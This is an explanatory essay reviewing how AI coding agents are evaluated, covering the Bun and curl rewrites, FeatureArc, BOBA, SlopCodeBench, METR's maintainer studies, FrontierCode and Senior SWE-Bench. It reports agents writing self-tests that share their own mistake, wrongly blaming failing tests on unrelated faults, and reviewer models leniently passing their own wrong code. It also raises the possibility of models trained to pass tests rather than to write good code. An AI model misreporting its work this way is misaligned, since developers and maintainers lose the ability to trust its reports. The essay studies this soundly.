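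Bun's public records support the main claims about the port. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* counts 6,755 commits, or saved sets of changes, and attributes 88 of them (about 1.3%) to Sumner because they carry the time zone of Sumner's computer. That share understates the human work, because watching agents and rewriting their instructions doesn't produce commits. The analysis also lists 113 Zig files as untranslated because it found no Rust files with matching names. But it reports that the finished program contains no compiled Zig, so the agents had probably put that code in files with other names.

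Outside evidence suggests that the new version works in practice. Willison examined a copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun inside it, so many people were already running the port without having chosen to. Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, was out by September. Sumner's count of 19 known regressions is harder to interpret, because he made it before that release, when fewer people had tried the new version on their own projects, and it can't include bugs that nobody had reported.

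GitHub's claim that "just one engineer and a team of agents" did the port is true only in a narrow sense, according to Jovanović, because teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the harness to other software. No person read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, an average of over 6,000 lines of finished Rust each.

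A successful port can also fall behind if other people are still changing the original program. In November 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, responded to several attempts by outsiders to rewrite it in Rust with agents. In a little over three weeks, the agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. Over the same period, Stenberg's team fixed more than 200 bugs in the original, and none of the rewrites had those fixes. Bun and GitHub largely avoided this problem because the people who maintained the old program also replaced it.

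## Do agents notice their own errors when they extend their own code?

In SWE-bench, the agent makes one change to code that a project's maintainers had already accepted, and nobody builds on the result. Professional programmers spend much of their time extending code they wrote themselves, so they have to deal with their own earlier bugs and poor decisions. A benchmark made of separate tasks can't measure how well an agent does this, however many tasks it has.

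FeatureArc, a Tencent benchmark, was designed to measure whether agents notice their own errors as they extend one feature through several stages. Wang and colleagues took 73 features from the histories of 53 real projects and divided them into 263 stages. For one feature, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds a version that waits for the job to finish, and the third lets the job accept files. The median reference solution for a stage changes 426 lines of source code, compared with about 15 in SWE-bench.

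For each stage, the agent receives a description of the required behaviour and the names, types and error messages that other code will rely on. It works in one continuous session and can write and run any tests it likes. It never learns how it did on a stage's hidden tests, and it starts the next stage from the code it has just written. After the last stage, a separate set of hidden tests checks the whole feature.

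Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of help a user can give after a failed stage: explain the repair, point out what is wrong, say only that the stage failed, or say nothing and send the next request. FeatureArc tests the last level, which gives the agent the least help, so its results apply to agents that get no feedback from users about their failures.

### From the first stage to the whole feature

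The ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features, while GPT-6 Astra passed 67.1% and completed 37.0%. The agents completed 44.4% of features with two stages but 1.5% of those with five or more.

A fall like this could happen even if errors didn't spread from one stage to the next. An agent with a 62.7% chance of passing each stage, regardless of what happened before, would pass three stages in a row about 25% of the time (0.627³), and the average feature has 3.6 stages. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports a similar pattern in chains of 20 requests. Ten agents completed 95% of the requests when they took them one at a time. At that rate, they would complete 20 in a row about 36% of the time. They got through 39% of the chains without a miss or a regression,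 and 51% of the chains ended with all the tests passing.

Agents in FeatureArc met a stage's new requirements in 70.2% of cases if they had passed the previous stage, and in 22.6% if they had failed it. Hard features could produce this gap even if no errors carried over from one stage to the next, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents at the same stage of the same feature. The gap was only slightly smaller, at 72.6% against 29.0%. But this comparison doesn't control for differences in ability between agents, and weaker agents fail more often at every stage.

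Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used a cleaner design, giving the same agent the same later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from code the agent had changed itself. Over 1,996 such pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. In the 68% of pairs where that code already failed tests from an earlier task, the drop was 7.6 points. Where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, there was no measurable drop.

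*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports larger losses when agents build on an undetected error. They score 9 to 19 points lower than on the same request starting from the developers' code. It also finds that agents' code is a good base if it works, with scores only about one point lower on average than when building on human code.

Undetected errors therefore do real harm, but they probably account for only part of the 48-point gap in FeatureArc. They may still do more harm in FeatureArc than in the study by Pan and colleagues, where more than a quarter of the later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones.

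### How one misreading reaches three stages

Suppose a freelancer asks an agent to write a billing program. The first request is to add up a day's work, rounding each entry up to the next quarter of an hour. The agent misreads this and rounds the total instead. Two 20-minute entries should come to 60 minutes, because each rounds up to 30, but the agent's code adds them to get 40 and rounds that up to 45.

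| Stage | Request | Right answer | Agent's code | Agent's test expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add up the day's work | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 2 | Work out the bill at $60 an hour | $60 | $45 | $45 |
| 3 | Add 20% tax | $72 | $54 | $54 |

The agent makes only one mistake, misreading the first request, but all three stages give the wrong answer. Its own tests pass every time because it worked out the expected answers from the same misreading. The code it adds in the second and third stages is correct but passes on the wrong number. To find the error, the agent would have to reread the first request, and nothing in the later requests prompts it to.

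Wang and colleagues found that inherited errors contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages, fully explaining the failure in 47.1% and partly explaining it in 25.9%. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an agent split some input into lines incorrectly and failed the hidden tests. It succeeded at the next task when it started from the developers' code, but failed when it started from its own because it reused its faulty logic.

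A regression occurs when a change breaks something that worked, so an inherited error isn't one. The agent would have caused a regression if it had rounded each entry correctly in the first stage and then broken the rounding while adding tax. In FeatureArc, only 3.3% of the runs whose finished feature worked had broken something else in the program. *ChainSWE* (2026), which gives agents several bugs to fix in the same code, reports a similar pattern. Among later failures that could be traced to a single file, the agent had more often left out something the later fix needed than changed too much.

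However, the 3.3% covers only the most successful runs. Of all runs, 11.1% ended with existing behaviour broken. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents broke a previously passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model. Those figures count any break during 20 requests, even one the agent later repaired. If every request carried the same risk, that risk would be about 1% to 3%. Even a small risk per change can therefore make regressions common over a long project.

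### What a passing self-test is worth

Agents usually stop when their own tests pass. In FeatureArc, 73.8% of stages ended that way, but passing those tests was a weak indicator of whether the agent had met the new requirements.

| How the stage ended | Stages that met the new requirements |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Last self-test failed | 45.2% |
| Last self-test passed | 52.7% |
| Last self-test passed, after a passed stage | 71.3% |
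| Last self-test passed, after a failed stage | 24.5% |

The odds of success differ by only 7.5 points depending on whether the last self-test passed. The gap is 5 points when agents at the same stage of the same feature are compared. The last two rows differ far more because a self-test on top of an undetected error tends to pass despite that error. The weak link between self-tests and success is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that 84.2% of verdicts stayed the same in cases where an instruction changed whether an agent wrote tests.

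Failing self-tests were also poor evidence, partly because agents seldom investigated them. In 321 (87.5%) of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an existing fault. Agents could easily have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 cases (7.2%). Without that check they were guessing, though some of their claims were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test met the new requirements.

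More thorough testing helped somewhat. When the agent's checks covered every stated requirement, 54.9% of stages met the new requirements, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. A check that covers a requirement can still miss an error if its expected answer is wrong, as it was in the example of the freelancer's 45 minutes.

Some errors were much simpler than a misreading. In 236 of the 1,304 stages where the agent's code did not meet the new requirements, the hidden tests did not compile with it, most often because a name was missing or a type was wrong. About three quarters of the missing names appeared in the instructions for that stage or an earlier one.

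### What agents do when they notice an error

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly at detecting errors. That is plausible, but the errors an agent notices by itself are probably easier to repair than the ones it misses.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* describes a better test of this, because the agents did not choose which errors they heard about. After each failed request, they received a message saying only that verification had failed, and they had one chance to make repairs. The message raised the share of newly failing tests that agents went on to repair from 8–30% to 28–60%, depending on the model, and the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Agents therefore repair more errors when they know something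 is wrong, but many errors remain even then.

A second agent may not reliably catch the first agent's errors. The same researchers asked ten models to review finished code, half of which was wrong, and let them write and run tests. The models' verdicts were correct 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of the models accepted most of the wrong code, and the other three rejected about half of the correct code.

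Those three models, all from OpenAI, each accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, but only 37% to 52% of the wrong code by other models. The review was harder than usual because the models that wrote the wrong code had already tested it and treated it as finished, but a reviewer is there to catch the errors that remain at that point.

A person who tries out each feature before asking for the next can do better, even without reading the code. Occasional false alarms do little harm. When the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions, chain completion fell by at most 2 points.

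### Can the labels and hidden tests be trusted?

Hidden tests can show that a stage failed, but not whether the agent noticed. To judge that, Wang and colleagues had three AI models read the record of each run and took the majority view. The study's first author then labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers. These labels matched the majority view in 56 of 60 cases on whether the agent had noticed an earlier error, and in all 90 cases on whether it had inherited one.

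One of the three models, Tencent's own Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also one of the ten agents tested. It had the lowest rate of missed errors, at 90.2%. But every agent missed at least 90% of errors, so a small bias in the labels would not change the main finding.

Unfair hidden tests would be a bigger problem, because some "errors" might then be correct work. The researchers removed seven of 100 candidate tasks for defects before choosing the final set. Afterwards, the first author examined 60 stages in which the agent had no earlier failure, had checked every requirement and had passed its own tests, yet failed the hidden ones. For each stage, the author looked for the basis of the first expectation that the agent's code did not meet:

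- In 34 stages, the instructions stated it.
- In 12, it followed from the instructions.
- In 14, it followed from the code that was there at the start.

In all 60 cases, the expectation had a basis. If the sample was random and the judgements were right, the true share of baseless expectations in such cases is probably below 5%. But one person made all the judgements, and that person had helped build the benchmark. Other reviewers might also disagree about the last 14 cases, where the agent had to work out an unwritten convention. People had also screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's later audit still found many flawed ones.

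### Code that works but gets worse

FeatureArc measures only whether the code works. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) also measures how the code's quality changes as an agent keeps extending it. The benchmark now has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder and only a description of what the program should do, so it has to choose the design itself. In one problem, it writes a tool that searches Python code and later has to support other languages. If it scattered Python-specific logic through the program at the start, it then has a lot to rewrite.

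One of their two quality measures is structural erosion, which is high when a few complicated functions hold most of the program's logic. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one. Each function gets a weight, called its mass:

$$\text{mass}=\text{complexity}\times\sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

$$\text{erosion}=\frac{\text{mass of functions with complexity above 10}}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

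If a program has one 100-line function of complexity 20 and two 16-line functions of complexity 5, their masses are 200, 20 and 20, so erosion is 200/240, or 0.83. Splitting the large function into four parts of complexity 5 reduces erosion to zero.

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as code that calculates a maximum without using Python's built-in function.

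Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. It had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same two branches for each of seven options.

Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. Both measures also grew at least five times as fast per checkpoint as between sampled versions of the human projects. The growth rates aren't quite comparable, since a checkpoint can add a large new feature to a small program, while many of the human projects were already mature.

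Telling agents to avoid bad habits made their code cleaner from the start, but the code generally kept getting worse at about the same rate. These instructions also slightly reduced the share of checkpoints the agents solved.

The newest models have improved on some of these figures. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, which covered 34 runs in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the most checkpoints under the strictest rule, which requires passing every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. It solved 32 of 196 (16.3%), only three more than GPT-5.5 had in the spring. Its verbosity was 0.16, slightly below the human average Orlanski and colleagues had found, but its erosion was 0.56, and 0.70 in a run at a lower effort setting.

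The low scores partly reflect how strict the rule is. GPT-6 Astra passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the instructions state or show, at 69.4% of checkpoints. The full set of tests also includes unusual cases that agents have to work out for themselves, and one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail.

Poor structure barely predicted failure. The correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.02. Erosion's correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.17, and program length predicted cost better, at 0.50. Pan and colleagues also found that none of the code properties they measured was linked to failure on the next task, once the earlier tests passed. Both studies cover sequences of at most eight steps, so they can't rule out trouble later. They also measure the burden on the next agent, not on the project's maintainers, who have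 to read and understand the code themselves.

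## Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

Maintainers are responsible for a change after they accept it, so they usually want more than code that works. They also want tests and documentation for the change, a style that matches the surrounding code, and no edits to unrelated files. SWE-bench's tests don't check for these additional qualities, so an agent could solve every task and still leave maintainers with a lot of work.

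METR's August 2025 *Research Update* describes an early study that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent's changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the changes and found none that a maintainer could merge as is. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to bring a change up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests.

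Only four of the 15 had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job properly. Four changes are too few to estimate how often the agent's passing changes were unmergeable. Even if half of them had been mergeable, there was about a 6% chance that all four in the sample would be unmergeable. METR's researchers also judged the changes without the maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. The model is now long out of date, so the study matters mainly because of the larger one that followed.

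### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a second study, this time with four active maintainers as reviewers. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one works on Sphinx, which produces documentation; and one works on pytest, which runs tests. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified. Together the maintainers reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for the benchmark's tasks using five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

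Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written fixes and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub and accepted it or asked for changes, giving their main reason.

METR made two exceptions to normal practice. The projects' automated checks weren't available for such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This helped the agents, since missing tests were the only fault shared by all four passing changes in the 2025 study.

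Even so, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

Both of those figures include a correction. A reviewer may reject perfectly good code, and the human-written fixes give some idea of how often. The projects had accepted all of them in real life, but the maintainers in the study accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure:

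$$\text{adjusted acceptance}=\frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted change}}{\text{share of human-written fixes accepted}}$$

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It passes the tests on 60, and the maintainers accept 24 of those changes.

| | Agent | Human-written fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 60% | 100% |
| Maintainers accept | 24% | 68% |
| Adjusted acceptance | 24/68 = 35% | 68/68 = 100% |

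Acceptance is 36 points below the test score without the adjustment and 25 points below with it. The adjustment also lowers the share of passing changes that the maintainers reject from 60% to 41%.

The adjustment matters about as much in the real data, where it reduces the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. The agents passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%, so a gap of 34.9 points means the maintainers turned down more than 60% of the passing changes. The adjustment lowers this to around 45%, which METR reports as "roughly half".

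This method assumes that every rejected human fix was a reviewer's mistake, and that reviewers make such mistakes equally often with agents' code. If some of those rejections were sound, for instance because a project has raised its standards since the original fix, the adjustment makes the agents look better than they are. It raises the agents' results too little if maintainers recognised some of the old fixes and approved them without careful review.

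The 68% comes from a sample of only 47 fixes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The average gap would be roughly 18 or 30 points at the two ends of that range, so the maintainers were clearly stricter than the tests.

METR assumed that the tests never reject a valid change. It checked this using the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 issues, and found only one issue where the assumption was wrong. If unfair tests are as common as OpenAI's audit suggests, the true gap is smaller.

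### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could give three main reasons for asking for changes: the code didn't properly fix the issue, it broke something else, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first two reasons describe false passes, because the tests should have caught those faults. When a maintainer rejects code for its quality, the code may still behave correctly, as the tests indicated, and the objection is to how it is written.

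The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 got few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for quality. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement came from better code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

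METR does not conclude that these agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. A human contributor normally revises a change in response to the reviewer's comments, often more than once, while the agents had one attempt and got no feedback. Better instructions about each project's conventions might also have prevented many of the rejections. All the runs used one harness, and the models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so the study doesn't show how often maintainers would reject a current agent's work.

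Some of the rejected changes needed more than one small correction, though. METR also tried a looser rule, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the agents' success rates were still only about half their test scores.

### Is acceptance rising more slowly than test scores?

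METR fitted a straight line through the five models' results and found that the acceptance rate had risen 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. METR calls this evidence weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the result depends heavily on which data are included. If the difference is real, it could mean that developers are training models to pass tests rather than to write good code.

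| Data used | How much more slowly acceptance rose, in points a year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, without the adjustment | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that led the field when they came out | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx tasks only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn tasks only | −12.1 | 10.0 |

The negative figure for scikit-learn means acceptance rose faster than the test score there. Without the weaker GPT-5, the difference in the third row is much smaller than its standard error.

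Even if acceptance reliably rose by fewer points than the test score, that wouldn't show that passing code was getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass. If the test score rises from 40% to 60%, the share of all changes they accept rises from 20% to 30%. That is a gain of 10 points against 20, even though a passing change is as likely to be accepted as before. The share of passing changes that maintainers accept would be more informative, but METR had only 30 to 63 passing changes per model, too few to track that share over time.

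The comparison would also come out differently today simply because the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified are now around 97%. They can hardly rise further, while acceptance rates still can.

### Turning a review into a score

Asking maintainers is slow, and every new model needs new reviews. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to avoid this with a benchmark called FrontierCode. Maintainers write down what they would require of a change, and software then checks any number of solutions against those requirements. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June 2026. It has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and the maintainers who built them spent more than 40 hours on each. For each task, the agent gets a short description and the project's guidelines on testing and style.

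| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work without breaking anything? | Hidden tests, plus the project's own build and formatting commands |
| Are the agent's own tests any good? | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the change stay within its task? | Limits on which files may change, how many lines, and sometimes where in a file |
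| Does it work if it is built differently from the reference solution? | A model adapts the tests to the agent's code, and the tests then run as usual |
| Is it well written? | A model compares the change with a written criterion and gives it a score, which must reach a threshold |

Running the agent's tests on the old code automates TDD's red step. It catches tests that don't exercise the bug, but not tests that expect the wrong answer. In the `parse_duration` example, a test that "1h30m" gives 90 already passes on the old code, so it doesn't exercise the bug. A test that "45m" gives 45 fails there, as it should, but so would a test that "45m" gives 46.

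Adapting the tests deals with false failures like the one in pylint, where a correct solution failed because a function had a different name. A model can change the name in the test before running it. But the model may also edit the agent's code to fit the tests, and a careless edit could fix a bug the test was meant to catch.

Each criterion is either a blocker, which the maintainer would insist on, or a non-blocker, which makes the code better but wouldn't hold up the merge. A change passes if it meets every blocker. Its score is then

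$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if it fails any blocker}\\[4pt] \dfrac{\text{weight of the criteria it meets}}{\text{weight of all criteria}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the blockers have a total weight of 6, readable code has a weight of 3 and precise type hints have a weight of 1. A change that meets all the blockers and has precise type hints but is hard to read scores 70%. A change that fails even one blocker scores 0%, however readable it is.

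Before Cognition accepts a task, its author must try to pass the criteria with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy programmer might, and then check whether a correct solution that differs from the reference fails. The author also writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. These precautions are sensible, and SWE-bench's automatic method of collecting tasks included nothing like them.

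### Two ways to print a warning

One of the tasks comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. The program prints warnings in many places, and the maintainer wants all of them to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the word "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the channel that programs use for messages about problems. The function hands back that channel, so the programmer can keep adding text to it. Some warnings are several lines long. Simplified, the maintainer wants those written like this:

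`LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n" << "Second line\n";`

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something closer to this:

`LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"; std::cerr << "Second line\n";`

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place, and no test of the program's current behaviour could distinguish them. But if the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write warnings to a file, the whole warning moves to the file in the first version, while only its first line does in the second, and someone has to search the program for the rest. The maintainer made this a blocker, so Claude's change scores zero.

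The objection is good, since the requested function was meant to put all warning output in one place. But a zero seems a harsh measure of the change's usefulness. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would leave a short comment, and the agent could probably fix every instance within minutes. FrontierCode, like METR's studies, gives the agent no chance to do so.

### What the scores mean from one version to the next

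Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at launch, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 4.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. Each larger set includes the smaller ones, so its score works out to about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. The headline score is low largely because it covers only the hardest tasks.

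The 13.4% figure also doesn't mean that maintainers would reject most code that passes the tests, because a change scores zero whether it doesn't work or works but breaks a rule about scope. METR's study gives more direct evidence about passing code, because its maintainers judged those changes separately.

The scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. A month after launch, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 46.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the 100-task set of version 1.1, up from 34.3% at launch. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that runs in this version score zero if Cognition flags them for looking up solutions on the internet. That rule can't raise a score, so other changes must explain the 12-point increase.

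The next version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, went in the opposite direction, with tasks from more projects, larger changes and 43% more blockers. The table gives some models' scores on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
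| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The best and worst of the five models are 28 points apart on version 2.0 but only 10 points apart on version 1.1, so a buyer who looked only at version 1.1 would have thought the models fairly close. Passing changes can lose points on non-blockers, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% is lower than the share of its changes that passed, unless every passing change was perfect. For example, if half of a model's changes pass and they average 90%, its score is 45%.

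Version 2.0 emphasizes what Cognition calls thoroughness more. If the request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should find and fix both. Many maintainers would be pleased with that, but others would want the second fix in a separate pull request, and FrontierCode itself has limits on scope. The maintainer who writes the criteria for each task decides how much the agent should change, but an agent new to the project may have to guess.

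FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because the task review found an unusual case that the original missed. Some of those merged changes might well fail the benchmark. METR adjusted for this sort of strictness by dividing its results by the acceptance rate of human-written fixes, but FrontierCode's score has no such adjustment. A score of 45.5% therefore isn't an estimate of how much of the agent's work maintainers would merge.

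### A benchmark from a company that sells agents

Cognition sells Devin and trains its own coding models, so it gains if buyers trust a benchmark on which those models do well. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the new model by noting that it scored within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at a much lower cost. Pan, Baronio and colleagues say the company has applied its principles of good software engineering in designing FrontierCode and in training its models. That training might teach a model to write better code in general or just to meet the standards of one benchmark.

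SWE-2's fall from 50.0% to 23.9% is weak evidence of the second, because Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, which fell just as far. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 points on the new one, so whatever the extra training taught it carried over to the new tasks. Cognition also published a result that makes its own model look much worse than competitors' models. Neither fact rules out a bias towards Cognition's idea of good code, because the company designed both versions.

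Outsiders have limited means of checking the benchmark because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent them from ending up in training data. That is a reasonable precaution given what happened to SWE-bench Verified, but the audits that found faults in the older benchmarks were possible because other people could read the tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which would include audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests and checks for leaked answers.

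FrontierCode provides part of such a trail by publishing its methods and an example task. In *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, Artificial Analysis also runs its own implementation of version 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. An independent run can reveal scores that Cognition got wrong or a set-up that favoured a particular model, but not an unfair criterion that both runs use.

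Cognition's main accuracy figure for FrontierCode is hard to interpret because the launch announcement describes it in two ways: as 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, and as 81% fewer wrong verdicts of all kinds than other leading benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak baseline, since OpenAI judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken.

### Can a model judge good taste?

Senior SWE-Bench, which Snorkel AI developed with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, relies even more heavily on model graders. Its 100 tasks come from 12 projects and are written like messages from a colleague (Snorkel AI, *Senior SWE-Bench*, 2026). One task asks for a way to run an evaluation in several steps. The original developer made the program look for a folder called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked equally well, and the request doesn't mention either.

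Tests written in advance can't allow for every such choice, so a second agent reads the finished code and writes tests to fit it, following an expert's instructions. Another model reviews those tests and can throw out a trial if the testing agent seems to be helping the solution pass. Snorkel AI says this is rare. Then a "taste judge" compares the code with the rest of the project and with the reference solution.

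In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest "tasteful solve" rate, at 29.1%. No model produced a tasteful solution for about half of the tasks, yet at least one agent passed the basic behaviour checks on most of those. This looks like the gap METR found between code that works and code that a reviewer would accept. Whether it is the same gap depends on how well the judge's taste matches a maintainer's.

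In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu gives reasons to doubt that maintainers would accept code that passes the tests. One condition for a tasteful solution is that it be less than twice as long as the reference, counting both added and deleted lines. For one task, the reference has 61 lines and a model passed with 121, the most it could have without failing.

The rule works worst on very small fixes. In a task from Plausible, a tool for measuring website traffic, the reference replaces one line, which counts as two, so a tasteful solution can have at most three. Claude Opus 4.7 made what appears to be the same fix but spread the new code over four lines for readability. It failed because that counted as five lines. Claude Fable 5 made a broader fix in a different file and also failed. Luu thinks a reviewer might fairly object to how much that fix changed, but not to its length.

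The judge model's verdicts also vary. Luu had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which apparently produced the official grades, grade the same solutions written by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ten more times. The new verdict differed from the published one 23% of the time. Almost all of the inconsistency came from comparing the code's taste with the reference. Verdicts changed only 5% of the time on whether the code followed the project's practices and 3% of the time on whether it met the task's own criteria. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the grading, the number of solutions judged tasteful fell by more than half.

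Snorkel AI acknowledges that parts of the grading are random but considers the process reliable enough given what it adds. It repeatedly runs the testing agent on the reference solution, which must always pass, and on an empty solution, which must always fail. These are the two easiest cases, though, and the code that matters most for a score falls between them. The runs also check only the tests, not the taste judge.

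Human reviewers are inconsistent too. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human fixes that their projects had once accepted, which is more than the 23% of verdicts that changed in Luu's trial. METR compared different people's decisions years apart, while Luu asked one model the same question again, so the figures aren't equivalent. But a benchmark whose verdicts occasionally differed from a maintainer's would be no worse than a second maintainer, whose verdicts would sometimes differ too.

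*SlopCodeBench* avoids the inconsistency by calculating code quality with fixed formulas, but these don't account for what a particular project's maintainers prefer. FrontierCode has a maintainer of each project write the criteria and uses ordinary tests and commands wherever it can, so fewer of its verdicts should depend on a model's judgment. It also averages five runs of each model, while Senior SWE-Bench, according to Luu, ran each model once. With 100 tasks and a single run, a score near 25% has a standard error of about four points, so Luu is right to dismiss a lead of 25.0% over 24.4% as meaningless.

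Repeated runs don't help if the model used as a judge is consistently too strict or too lenient, as at least one of Luu's two judges must have been. Evaluators can check for this by showing the same solutions to the project's maintainers without saying who wrote them, as METR did, and counting how often the maintainers and the model agree.

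## Do higher scores show up in the software that organisations ship?

Even a change that a maintainer would gladly accept may do little for users. It may sit in a queue for review, miss the next release or improve a feature that nobody uses. Claims about what coding agents have done for software often mix up four quantities:

| Quantity | Typical measure | Why a rise may go no further |
|---|---|---|
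| Tasks solved alone | Share of benchmark tasks passed | Developers have other tasks, or lose the time saved to checking |
| Code written | Lines or commits per developer | The code is wordier, or waits for review |
| Changes accepted | Merged pull requests | Reviewers have become more lenient, or the changes matter little |
| Software released | Releases or new apps | Few people use the result |

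Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new lines are as good as the old ones and no more verbose, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. The assumption about verbosity is also doubtful, since Orlanski and colleagues found that agents' code was much more verbose than human code.

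### Do agents save developers time?

METR tested this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The AI tools they used are long out of date, but the developers were no faster with them even though a model of that period, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could already pass the tests on many real issues by itself.

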